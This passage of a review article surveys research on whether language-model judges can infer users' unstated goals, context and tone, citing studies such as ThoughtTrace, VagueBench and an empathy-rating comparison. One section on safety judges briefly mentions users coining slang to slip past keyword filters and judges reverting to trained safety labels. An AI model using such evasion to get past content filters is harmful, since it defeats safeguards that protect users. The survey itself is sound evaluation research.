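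Sikes and Sreedharan tested inference with planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or directing satellites, for which they knew the right answer. In each puzzle, a human had two to six goals and a robot was given only some of them. A language model received the rules of the puzzle, the robot's goals and the plan that the human expected the robot to follow, and had to name all the human's goals. This is much more evidence than a chat transcript usually offers. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the strongest model in the test, found between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of puzzle. It found all of them, without adding false ones, in only 15% to 56% of puzzles. None of the models asked the human a question unless the researchers told them to. When they did, their results improved greatly on some types of puzzle.

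### How well models infer what users were thinking

Real users can want almost anything, whereas puzzles have a fixed list of possible goals. Ordinary chat logs rarely record what the user wanted, so *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked users to write it down as they chatted. The study recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person chose two everyday tasks and spent up to ten minutes on each with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of 20 models, and participants didn't know which.

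Participants could click a button under each of their own messages and note why they sent it. They could also note their reaction to each of the chatbot's replies, including where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied. The chatbot never received these notes. Participants could attach several notes to one message and keep writing them after the ten minutes were up. Afterwards they described what they had done and what they had expected from the chatbot. The collection has 2,155 conversations, with 17,058 messages and 10,174 notes.

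The notes contain all the layers of intent. GPT-5.4 sorted the reasons by type, and the largest group (36.9%) gave the goal or motive behind the task. Another 29.6% described the user's circumstances or expectations for the answer's content or style. Most reactions were positive, but 24.4% expressed dissatisfaction with a reply's content, coverage or presentation.

Jin and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 could infer the notes. To infer a reason, a model read the conversation up to the user's message and wrote one sentence from the user's point of view. To infer a reaction, it read the conversation up to the chatbot's reply, plus the user's next message if there was one. A different language model scored each guess from 1 to 5 against the user's note. A 3 meant the guess captured part of the thought but not its core, and a 4 meant it captured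 most of the thought.

| Average score out of 5 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for sending a message | 2.83 | 3.02 | 2.94 | 2.93 |
| Reaction to a reply | 2.36 | 2.87 | 2.40 | 2.54 |

On average, the models missed the main point of what users reported thinking. They did worse on users' reactions to replies, even though they could often see the user's next message. These reactions matter more for judging understanding, because a judge has to decide whether a reply gave the user what they wanted.

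One participant asked for a three-day gym plan. The chatbot gave him one, with added advice on nutrition, cardio and next steps, and he then asked for a five-day diet of 2,200 calories a day. Gemini inferred that he was happy with the plan, but in his note he complained that he had asked only for the plan and had not wanted tips or nutrition advice. Another participant asked for a quick meal before the gym, was offered one with microwaved rice, and replied that he had no microwave. GPT-5.4 inferred that he was partly dissatisfied, but in his note he called the answer very detailed and really good. In both cases the follow-up message was misleading about what the user thought of the reply.

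Not all of the low scores represent failures that would matter to a user. One student was getting help with his timetable and wrote that people at home kept interrupting him to ask for favours. Claude inferred that he wanted advice on handling the interruptions. He explained in his note that he had felt close to a solution and had remembered another big problem, which he mentioned so that the plan would suit him better. The guess scored 1 out of 5, but an assistant that acted on it would probably have helped him. A score for matching someone's thoughts can understate a model's ability to work out what to do next.

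Language models did the scoring, and GPT-5.4's guesses went to different graders from the other two models' guesses, so its lower scores may partly reflect stricter graders. The test compared models only with one another, so it does not show whether a human reader of the same transcripts would do better. Jin and colleagues separately had a model score how fully each message expressed the user's reason, and the average was 3.22 out of 5. The two scales are worded differently, so 3.22 and 2.93 are not strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that the models' guesses came closer to the reason than the message did.

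The notes are imperfect evidence too. Jin and colleagues treat them as reports of participants' thoughts, which may differ from the thoughts themselves. Participants may have formed clearer opinions than usual because they knew they would have to explain themselves, and they couldn't write down preferences they weren't aware of. The man who complained about nutrition advice and immediately asked for a diet may have had mixed feelings that his note didn't capture. Even so, the notes come from the users themselves, whereas annotators' labels usually come from someone else.

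The users' notes also helped the three models predict what users would write next. The predictions scored an average of 21.6 out of 100 for similarity to the real message without the notes, and 30.6 with them. This test used only notes that a model had rated as informative, so the average note would probably help less. In one conversation, a user received a five-day itinerary for Paris that ended with questions about dates and budget. Without her notes, the models expected her to answer the questions or ask for more detail. Her note said that there was too much information, and she then asked for the top three things to do.

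### What the 25.6% gain measured

The best-known result in *ThoughtTrace* is a 25.6% gain in win rate from training a model on users' thoughts. No users took part in measuring this gain, so it isn't evidence that users preferred the trained model's replies.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies that participants had disliked, using each participant's private note as a guide. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to prefer the rewritten replies to the originals. They tested it on Arena-Hard, a public set of difficult requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. After a correction for style features such as length, the model's win rate rose from 22.5% to 48.1%.

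Users' visible follow-up messages were enough to produce most of the gain. When GPT-5.4 based its rewrites on them instead of the private notes, the win rate reached 43.6%, which accounts for 21.1 of the 25.6 points. The other 4.5 points may partly reflect the amount of training material, since the notes yielded 1,000 pairs of replies and the follow-up messages only 450. The gap in the number of pairs also suggests that users often keep their dissatisfaction to themselves. With 1,000 pairs from WildChat, an older collection of chat logs, the model reached 41.5%, but those pairs came from different conversations. GPT-5.4 wrote the rewrites in every version, so some of the improvement probably came from imitating a much stronger model.

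GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard answers without access to anyone's private thoughts, and the requests did not come from the participants. The result is good evidence that users' notes are useful training material, but it is not evidence that the trained model understood users' unspoken purposes better, or that GPT-4o could have recognised such an improvement.

### Agreement when the need is written down

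Three other studies seem to give a more favourable picture of what judges can do with incomplete requests, but in each one the judge or annotator had the user's need in writing. Zhang and colleagues report kappas above 0.8 between a model and human annotators. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between its judge and people. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) relies on a judge to decide whether assistants have discovered what simulated users want.

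| Study | Task for the judge or annotator | What it had to work from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | List the goals and details in a query | The complete query | Kappa 0.83 and 0.81 between model and humans |
| Zhang and colleagues | Decide whether a vague query calls for a question | The vague query and the complete one | Humans said yes for 96% to 100% |
| Choi and colleagues | Check a reply against criteria | A checklist based on a known good answer | Correlation of 0.82 with people |
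| Tsaknakis and colleagues | Check a reply against hidden preferences | The list of preferences | Judge followed its instructions in 74% of conversations, according to other models |
| Jin and colleagues | Infer a user's reason or reaction | The conversation | 2.93 and 2.54 out of 5 |

Zhang and colleagues built a test called VagueBench by removing parts of 4,930 real queries that had contained all the necessary information, then testing whether assistants would ask for what was missing. For instance, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" becomes "Help me work on this article". This required a reliable list of what each complete query contained. A language model called GLM-5 and two people each made such a list for 50 complete queries. The two people's lists agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.87, and the model's agreed with theirs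 at 0.83 and 0.81. These figures measure careful reading of the complete queries, and no reader could tell from the shortened version that the user wanted five bullet points.

The figures also don't fit the method as the paper describes it. The researchers pooled every item that at least one of the three raters had listed and calculated kappa for each pair. Two raters can then agree that an item is absent only if the third has listed it, and that item counts as a disagreement in both of the other pairs. The three kappas therefore can't all be above 0.5. Either the pool contained other items or the researchers calculated kappa differently. The high figures need an explanation, though they may still fairly describe how well the model reads.

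Choi and colleagues took 653 questions with pictures from Korean online forums. In one, a dog has torn a strip of wood-effect trim off a wall, and the owner asks where to buy more. Under the judge's checklist, a good answer identifies the trim as wooden skirting board and recommends searching for it online under that name. A model drafted the checklists from forum answers, giving priority to those that the asker had accepted or that had attracted a lot of interest, and seven annotators then corrected the drafts. Other people had therefore already worked out what the owner needed before the judge, GPT-5-Mini, saw an assistant's reply.

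The annotators also removed any question that even one of them considered unsuitable, for example because it was unclear, so the most ambiguous requests probably never reached the judge. Four people then rated how appropriate the judge's verdicts were for 250 replies. Because they could see the verdicts, they may have been more inclined to agree than if they had scored the replies independently. Where people and the judge disagreed, the judge had often matched keywords superficially or been too lenient. The assistants had a harder task than the judge because they had no checklist. Six of them scored 8 to 22 points higher when a rewritten question supplied the missing information.

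In the study by Tsaknakis and colleagues, GPT-4o played a user with up to three hidden preferences. For example, one user asks for restaurants in Mumbai without first mentioning that they avoid spicy food. The assistant could ask up to ten questions and had to make a recommendation after each answer. GPT-4o also judged the recommendations against the list of preferences. When users had three preferences, the assistants eventually satisfied all of them about 90% of the time on medical questions but no more than 50% of the time on shopping. The assistants' most frequent mistakes were to neglect, contradict or only partly apply a preference they had already discovered. In a related task on summarising patents, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 64% to 100% when the user was free to comment on drafts.

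That study used three Claude models, rather than people, to check its judge. They read the conversations and decided by majority vote whether the judge had followed its instructions. They found that GPT-4o had done so in 74% of conversations, and GPT-4o mini, when it was the judge, in only 41%. A conversation could contain several verdicts, so the share of GPT-4o's verdicts that were wrong may be well below 26%. GPT-4o is also an old model now. But if the Claude models were right, a judge can make a fair number of mistakes even when it is given the user's preferences.

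Together, these studies support using a judge to check whether an assistant understood a need that somebody has stated, but they offer little evidence about whether a judge can infer an unstated one. Only the *ThoughtTrace* test made models work from the conversation alone and compared the results with what users had reported.

### Looking up the need, or asking

An assistant that doesn't know what a user wants can sometimes find out, and a judge may then have to assess how it did so. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simulated town. A user who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may want to know her location, but may also be wondering whether she is free to talk. Before answering, the AURA system lists possible unspoken needs and estimates, from 0 to 1, how far they are from the literal question. In this example it estimated 0.6, which allowed it up to three look-ups. It stopped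 after two because one had shown that Lin Wei was busy.

On 100 queries of this kind, AURA's answers covered the implicit need better than those of a similar system without the estimate. The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.07 on the study's measure. GPT-4o mini was both the assistant and the judge in the main experiments. The estimate was useful for triggering look-ups but poor at predicting how valuable they would be, and across bands of the score the correlation was negative (−0.33).

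The system gained nothing on two other tests where the hidden information could not be looked up, which fits the argument from missing evidence. People also had some trouble identifying unspoken needs. Li and colleagues sorted these needs into five types, including availability, mood and hidden goals, and their annotators agreed on the type with a kappa of 0.61 on a pilot set of 25 queries. The two annotators in VagueBench, who only had to list what a complete query contained, reached 0.87. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but people may well agree less about what a user left out than about what the user said.

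When there is nothing to look up, the obvious remedy is to ask the user, but assistants seldom do. On VagueBench, none of the seven standard models asked a question on more than 11% of the vague queries, and GPT-5.4 asked on only 1.6% of those where the goal was unclear but the details were still there. A prompt that encouraged Qwen3.5-27B to ask raised its rate on these queries from 1.6% to 38.4%, but it also asked questions on 42.8% of the complete queries, which needed none. Zhang and colleagues had more success with training the model. Their version asked questions on 88.4% of the queries with unclear goals and only 5.2% of the complete ones, although the simulated users in the test always cooperated.

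Real users may be less patient. One *ThoughtTrace* participant, who wanted help with anxiety, got a question at the end of every reply and eventually wrote, "Why do you always ask me questions instead of giving me solutions?" A judge that simply rewards clarifying questions would have scored that assistant highly.

It is easier to judge whether a question was worth asking when you know what the answer would have been. The two people who decided that nearly all of VagueBench's vague queries called for a question had this advantage, because they could see the complete query. A judge that saw only "Help me work on this article" would probably agree with them, but "make it shorter and more confident" would be harder to judge. A question about who will read the email would help the man who wants to keep his manager's goodwill but annoy a user whose manager only wants a one-line no.

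### Intent scores in use

Microsoft's evaluation tools for developers include Intent Resolution, in which a language model scores from 1 to 5 how well an agent identified and resolved what the user wanted. The developer supplies the user's query and the agent's response, and can add descriptions of the agent's tools. These inputs include the user's purpose only if the user stated it. A 5 for the three-sentence email would mean that the assistant had dealt well with the judge's interpretation of the request.

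How useful the judge's score is depends on the product. If a bank's customers nearly always want one of a dozen services, the judge will usually interpret their requests correctly, and a low score is a useful sign that the chatbot opened the wrong form or ignored half of the request. When users ask for emails to their managers, a developer would need to check how often the judge's interpretation matches the user's. She could use the method of *ThoughtTrace* and ask a sample of users to note privately what they want and how they react to each reply. Comparing the notes with the scores would show how often the judge gave a 5 to a reply that didn't give the user what they wanted.

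## Context and what a judge does with it

Two people ask an assistant "Is coffee good for you?" Both drink four cups a day and want to know whether to carry on, but one has high blood pressure. They have the same purpose but different contexts, and a cheerful answer about antioxidants and alertness suits only the person without high blood pressure. A judge could therefore infer the purpose correctly and still give the wrong verdict.

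A judge may never receive the fact about blood pressure, or it may receive the fact and give the answer the same grade it would have given without it. These failures need separate tests because supplying context fixes only the first.

### How often requests leave context out

The coffee question comes from *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which sampled 3,580 requests from five collections used to compare language models. About 70% of the requests came from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o labeled the requests by type, and a request could have several labels.

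| Type of request | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76.2% |
| Closed-ended | What is the capital of France? | 27.5% |
| Subjective | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 18.7% |
| Incomplete | What is the best team in the league? | 18.3% |
| Ambiguous | What is a transformer? | 1.9% |

Three models then judged whether each request needed more context, and all three agreed that 1,881 of them (53%) did. Zhang and colleagues found a similar share in queries to a commercial assistant. Both figures depend on how broadly "needing context" is defined. It is reasonable to ask how detailed the answer should be in response to almost any request, but a request to name the best team can't be answered without knowing the league. Only the 18% of requests labelled incomplete lacked essential information of this kind.

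Malaviya and colleagues represented the missing context as follow-up questions and answers. For a request about coffee, a question might be "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes". For a five-day trip to Switzerland, the questions cover budget, favourite activities and travelling companions. Language models wrote about nine questions per request and a range of possible answers to each. A group of 251 people checked a sample and found about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the sets of answers realistic. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question so that the answers together described one consistent user. Because that user was imaginary, the study can show how context affects a judge but not whether the judge served the person who originally typed the request.

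### What context did to the verdicts

The researchers compared three pairs of similarly ranked assistants in three settings. In the usual setting, neither the assistants nor the evaluators saw any context. In the second, only the evaluators saw the context, and they graded the answers for the imaginary user. In the third, both saw it. Five language models judged each pair, none of them an assistant in that pair. For each pair in each setting, three people also judged the answers to each of 100 requests.

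Context raised agreement among the judges by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points. Agreement here means the share of votes that matched the majority on each request. Without context, the judges scored 68%, 64% and 73% on the three pairs. When only the evaluators had context, the scores were 78%, 75% and 81%. The scores without context look better than they are, because the judges' own votes make up the majority. Five judges who each tossed a coin would score about 69%, which is higher than the real judges scored on two of the pairs, though the comparison isn't exact because the real judges could also vote for a tie.

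Some of that rise probably comes from the judging prompt, which told the judges to favour the answer that met more of the constraints in the context. Nine written constraints work much like a checklist, and judges who check the same items will tend to agree. Newer judges also agree when they use checklists. Choi and colleagues had GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash score 250 answers against their checklists for questions with pictures. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement like kappa that can handle several raters, was 0.87. They did not run the judges without the checklists, so the figure doesn't show how much the checklists helped.

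Context also changed which assistant won. Each cell below gives the winner and the share of comparisons each assistant won. The rest were ties.

| Pair | Evaluators | No context | Context for evaluators only | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Judges | Gemini, 53–39 | GPT-4o, 54–46 | GPT-4o, 68–32 |
| | People | Gemini, 49–40 | Gemini, 51–41 | GPT-4o, 53–33 |
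| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Judges | Claude, 47.4–47.1 | Llama, 55–45 | Claude, 75–24 |
| | People | Claude, 59–38 | Claude, 46–36 | Claude, 56–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | Judges | Gemma, 55–39 | Jamba, 53–47 | Gemma, 64–36 |
| | People | Jamba, 54–39 | Jamba, 50–37 | Gemma, 49–34 |

Malaviya and colleagues point out that GPT-4o went from losing to winning when both the assistants and the evaluators had the context. But the assistants wrote new answers in that setting, so GPT-4o may have won because it adapted better to the user, not because the judges worked differently. The effect on evaluators is easier to see when only they received the context, because the answers stayed the same. The judges then picked a different winner in all three pairs, while people's choice of winner didn't change in any. As a result, the judges came to agree with people on Gemma and Jamba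 but to disagree with them on the other two pairs.

People and judges also handled close comparisons differently. In the comparison of Claude and Llama, giving evaluators context raised the share of ties from 4% to 18% among people and cut it from 6% to under 1% among judges. When both answers suited the user, people tended to declare a tie, while the judges apparently found a constraint that one answer met slightly better. The judges in this study clearly used the context, but it is less clear that they weighed it as a person would.

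In the study, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant GPT-4o's answers, written without context, were to different kinds of user. The answers seemed to suit people with a basic knowledge of the topic, middle or high incomes and a Western background. Human ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture but only 0.28 for income, on 25 requests each. If a judge assumes the same typical user as the assistant, it will approve answers that fit that user and miss how badly they fit someone else.

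### When nobody supplies the facts

One reply can cover several circumstances, just as it can cover several purposes. For example, it can say that moderate coffee is fine for most adults but that anyone with high blood pressure should ask a doctor. Pregnancy, insomnia and several medicines matter too, but a reply that covered everything would be tedious for nearly everyone. To decide which exceptions belong, the judge has to weigh how many people each one affects and how serious the consequences are, which takes general knowledge but no knowledge of the particular user.

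Malaviya's study used assistants and judges from 2024. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with a recent judge, and it covers questions about Indian mutual funds. "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" has at least two right answers, because the fund has one version sold directly and another sold through distributors, with different fees. Over the same three years, the direct version returned 14.72% a year and the distributor version 13.97%. Yadav and colleagues call it a silent reading when an assistant gives one figure without naming the version.

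They distinguish this from a mislabel, in which the assistant gives a figure the wrong name. One assistant was asked how much money had flowed into equity funds. It reported the value of a record's "growth" field as the net inflow, but that field held the change in the funds' total assets, which was 2.9 times the inflow.

The researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, judge 162 answers that older assistants had written from such unclear records. Of these, 96 were wrong (44 mislabels and 52 silent readings) and 61 were acceptable. The researchers varied what they gave the judge besides the question and the answer.

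| Additional information for the judge | Wrong answers passed (of 96) | Mislabels identified (of 44) | Acceptable answers rejected (of 61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user meant | 18 | 14 | 15 |
| What the user meant, the data | 43 | 17 | 15 |
| What the user meant, the data, what each field measures | 0 | 40 | 23 |
| The data | 53 | 23 | 15 |
| The data, what each field measures | 42 | 40 | 17 |

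Adding only the data raised the number of wrong answers the judge passed from 18 to 43, probably because each wrong figure really was in the record, so the data seemed to support it. When the researchers also told the judge what every field measured, it passed none. When they then removed only the information about what the user had meant, and asked whether the reply answered the question as asked, the judge passed 42 wrong answers, all of them silent readings.

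This is the clearest evidence so far that a strong, current judge can check an answer against a stated need and still miss the same error when nobody states the need. The misses are partly understandable, because an answer that picks one interpretation without saying so still answers the vague question as asked. Yadav and colleagues suggest a rubric that requires the assistant to say which interpretation it used, but they did not test one. They designed the questions to produce failures, so the counts don't show how often assistants choose an interpretation without saying so in practice. The judge also rejected at least 15 of the 61 acceptable answers in every condition, so using it to filter answers would discard many good ones.

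A related check is to identify what kind of user an answer assumes. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) put the same short questions to chatbots in English and Chinese and recorded by hand which country's legal system each answer assumed. A judge could do the same from a transcript. "This answer assumes the user lives in the United States" is a claim about the text, and the developer can learn from it which users to worry about.

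### Facts and instructions that judges ignore

Even when a judge has the context, its training may outweigh it. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models specially trained to judge safety. Each judge read a user's request and a definition of safety, then labelled the request safe or unsafe.

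In one experiment, the researchers added an explanation of a term that the judge might not know. If people start writing "alky" for alcohol to get past keyword filters, for example, a judge may not recognize the word. On 194 English requests that mentioned slang or events from after July 2024, the explanations raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe requests that a judge flags with the share of its flagged requests that are unsafe. With the explanations, some cheaper judges caught up with GPT-5.2 and Claude. Irrelevant explanations did not noticeably hurt performance.

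The explanations brought no consistent gain on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and the judges kept their verdicts on more than 70% of them. Alloula and colleagues take this as a sign that judges rely on context only when they know little about a subject. The low rate of change is not a fault in itself, because an explanation never altered the right label, so a judge that already understood the slang had no reason to change its verdict.

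Changing the definition of safety was a harder test, because it did alter the right label. One new definition treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another was so strict that "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" became unsafe. The researchers measured how often a judge *j* changed its verdict:

$$\text{Steer}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f_j(x_i \mid s') \neq f_j(x_i \mid s)\}$$

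Here *f*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ | *s*) is the judge's label for request *x*ᵢ under the original definition *s*, and *s*′ is the new definition. The expression in braces is 1 when the label changes and 0 when it doesn't. On the multilingual requests, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the labels, but the judges changed an average of about 5%. The judges did no better with the original definition than with no definition, so their good scores with the original didn't prove that they had followed it.

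Two further experiments suggest that the judges understood their instructions. Most correctly applied an absurd definition under which only requests about ball sports were unsafe. But when the researchers added requests that were dangerous in the ordinary sense, some judges, including the Claude models, got 15% to 45% wrong. When the researchers kept the two changed definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges changed their labels more than twice as often. The word "safe" seems to have made them fall back on the rule they had learned in training.

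### From safety to helpfulness

Judges of helpfulness are probably more flexible than judges of safety. Developers train models not to relabel dangerous requests whenever a prompt tells them to, since that would make the models easy to misuse. They have less reason to train a model to favour warm emails whatever the prompt says. Most facts about a user, such as a small budget, also don't conflict with anything the judge learned in training. In Malaviya's study, giving context only to the judges raised GPT-4o's share of wins from 39% to 54% on the same answers. Telling Yadav's judge what the fields meant reduced the number of wrong answers it passed from 43 to zero.

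The risk is probably greatest when a user's situation calls for something that usually counts as bad. Even if a judge is told that the manager is leaving and wants only a one-line no for her records, it may mark a one-line email down as curt, because considerate emails to managers are usually longer. A developer could test for this by showing the judge a short email and a warm one twice, once with the message from the manager who wants one line and once with the message from a manager who values warmth, and counting how often its preference reverses. If the test included only managers who value warmth, a judge that always prefers the warm email would pass. Asking whether the reply is "one line long", without using the word "helpful", might avoid the problem as the labels 1 and 2 did, but Alloula and colleagues tested only safety.

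Tests in which an answer must fit a supplied document offer more direct evidence from outside safety. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, which has 2,000 pairs of answers. The judge must prefer the answer that handles the document better, applying the criteria in a set order. For instance, it compares completeness only if both answers are equally faithful to the document. The best judge was OpenAI's o1, which is now nearly two years old. It barely reached 55% in "consistent accuracy", which credits a judge only if it picks the right answer regardless of which answer is shown first. Guessing separately each time would score 25%, so o1 was well above chance but far from dependable.

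Kumar and colleagues found that judges without the relevant document did little better than chance, but o1's result shows that having the document doesn't guarantee a sound verdict. Part of the difficulty is deciding whether the document contains an answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a later collection of 1,220 pairs of answers to legal questions. In 957 of them, the two answers differ first in whether the assistant was right to answer or to decline. A judge can't do well on these by always rewarding confident answers or always rewarding caution, because the documents settle some questions and not others.

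### Long conversations

In a long conversation, the missing context may be many messages earlier in the transcript. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) reports that when an assistant received only the last message of a conversation, its answer was materially different in 44.7% of cases, by a weighted estimate. It might recommend another product, or answer a question instead of asking the user to clarify it. A developer who grades last messages without the earlier ones is therefore often grading the reply to a different request.

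A language model decided which differences were material. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers in 48 cases, it made the same decision in 91.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.83. The paper notes that this does not measure agreement with human experts. It recommends that evaluators keep the version of the conversation that the real product uses, including any shortening or summarising of earlier messages.

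Having the whole conversation helps a judge only if it notices when a message depends on earlier ones. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that answers questions about other machine-learning models' predictions. In one conversation about diabetes, a user asks "What if the glucose was 50?" and then "What if it was 105?" An older assistant changed the patient's body-mass index to 105 instead of the glucose. A judge that read only the second question couldn't tell what "it" meant, so it couldn't catch the mistake.

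A person and a language-model judge each decided whether users' questions needed the earlier conversation. They agreed about 90% of the time in conversations about a model that detects sentiment in text, but only 76.6% in conversations about a model that predicts heart rates. On whether the assistant had used the earlier messages coherently, they agreed more than 80% of the time for both topics. These percentages aren't corrected for chance, and each topic had only four conversations, all written by a language model. The experiments used a small Llama 3.1 model, so the 76.6% is a poor guide to what a current judge can do. The drop between topics is still a reason to check this step separately, since a judge that wrongly treats a message as self-contained won't look for the context it needs.

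### Constraints the user mentioned long ago

Earlier context can limit what counts as a good answer even when the later question has no word like "it" that refers back to that context. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they are preparing for an important exam and want to minimise distractions. Much later, the user asks whether to start a new TV series that everyone is talking about. The question makes sense on its own, and a friendly yes looks like a good answer to anyone who has forgotten the exam.

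The researchers had language models write short exchanges that revealed a goal, a value, a state of mind or the cause of a later change, each followed by a message to which that information mattered. They removed cases where similar wording gave the connection away, had people check the rest, and placed the exchange and the message far apart in long conversations. Even the best assistant, Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled only 26% of these cases correctly, compared with 72% of ordinary questions about facts from earlier in the conversation.

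The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a much easier task. Its prompt included the exchange about the exam as evidence, and it only had to decide whether the reply showed awareness of that exchange. Its agreement with two human annotators was 0.80 and 0.82, and their agreement with each other was 0.90. In at least one disagreement, the humans were wrong because they had followed a reference answer that gave the wrong day for a charity race, while the judge had relied on the conversation.

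That evidence mattered, because the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 25% of the cases right as an assistant, when it had the whole conversation but nothing marked the important exchange. The two figures measure different things, and a judge told to search a transcript for forgotten constraints might do better than an assistant without that warning. Still, we can't assume from these figures that a judge can find the important exchange itself just because it can grade the reply once someone has pointed that exchange out.

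Li and colleagues also found that replacing the judge with GPT-4o changed assistants' scores by at most 3.3 points. The scores in that comparison match those for the factual questions, so they are weak evidence of how stable the verdicts are on cases like the exam. The paper doesn't report human agreement separately for those cases either.

The judge's standard was also low, since a reply passed if it acknowledged the earlier exchange or adapted to it. "I know you have an exam coming up, but start the series anyway" would probably pass, though it may be poor advice. In other cases the standard may be too strict. One user says they gave up sugary drinks after a cousin was diagnosed with diabetes. Months later, they remark that they barely recognise the person who used to grab whatever sounded good. A warm reply that doesn't mention the cousin fails, although many users would be happy with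 it.

Assistants with stored memory raise the same problem over weeks or months. A developer can give the judge the memory entries the assistant had, so that it can check whether the reply took them into account, but the judge can't tell from the entries whether they are still true. Another user in *Locomo-Plus* is saving for a vintage convertible and says months later that their happiest moments come from camping trips, not from buying things. An assistant that stops helping them save for the car may have forgotten the goal or understood that the user was giving it up.

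## Tone and empathy

The man with the email was asking for a change of tone when he requested a "more confident" version. To check whether the assistant got the tone right, a developer could ask a judge whether the reply has a particular tone, whether that tone suits the occasion, or whether this user welcomed it. A judge may be able to answer one of these questions but not another.

A judge can identify a reply's tone from its words. The assistant's email to the manager has no apology, thanks or hedging, so a judge can cite their absence as evidence that the email is brisk. Whether a brisk tone is appropriate depends on who will read the email. A judge who has seen the manager's message would probably find the email too abrupt, while a judge who hasn't seen it has to rely on what emails to managers are usually like.

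A judge may be unable to tell from the transcript whether the user disliked the tone of a refusal written for him or was relieved that it didn't grovel. A reply such as "too cold" gives the judge some evidence, but many users don't comment, and follow-up messages can mislead, as they did in *ThoughtTrace*.

The same questions apply to an assistant's tone. Suppose the assistant had opened with "Saying no to your boss is so hard, and I'm really proud of you for trying." A judge would find warmth in that sentence but couldn't tell from it whether the user liked being spoken to that way.

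### Comparing judges with experts

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, tested how well judges rate the empathy people express when someone tells them about a problem. They took 50 English conversations from each of four collections. In Empathetic Dialogues, paid workers chatted about situations that matched an assigned emotion, such as fear or guilt. EPITOME contains posts and replies from mental-health forums on Reddit. For Perceived Empathy, people recorded an account of a complex personal situation and strangers replied in writing. In Lend an Ear, participants spent four minutes supporting a simulated partner who had a problem at work.

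Each collection had its own questions about the replies, 21 in total. Three communication experts, who also co-wrote the paper, answered every question, giving 1,050 ratings each. Crowd workers, members of the public paid for small online tasks, gave another 2,844 ratings in total. Three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave 1,050 ratings each. The models' ratings were similar, so the researchers used Gemini's for the main comparison. Its prompt explained empathic communication and included three examples that experts had scored.

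Most of the ratings were on scales of five or seven points, where a near miss matters less than a large disagreement. The researchers therefore used a weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,e_{ij}}$$

Here *o*ᵢⱼ is the share of conversations that one rater scored *i* and the other scored *j*, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. A disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5.

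The first column of figures in the table below shows the middle value for the three pairs of experts. The other two columns compare Gemini and the crowd with the experts' median rating.

| What the question asks about the reply | Collection | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | Perceived Empathy | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
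| Explores the person's experiences | EPITOME | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Shifts the focus to the supporter | Lend an Ear | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Encourages the person to say more | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Gives unsolicited advice | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Shows effort | Perceived Empathy | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Would make the person feel validated | Perceived Empathy | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
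| Would make the person feel understood | Perceived Empathy | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Would make the person feel affirmed | Perceived Empathy | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Gives emotional support | Perceived Empathy | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Would make the person feel accepted | Perceived Empathy | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Would make the person feel cared for | Perceived Empathy | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Would make the person feel seen | Perceived Empathy | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
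| Shows understanding of the person's feelings | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Expresses warmth or concern | EPITOME | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Is appropriate and on topic | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
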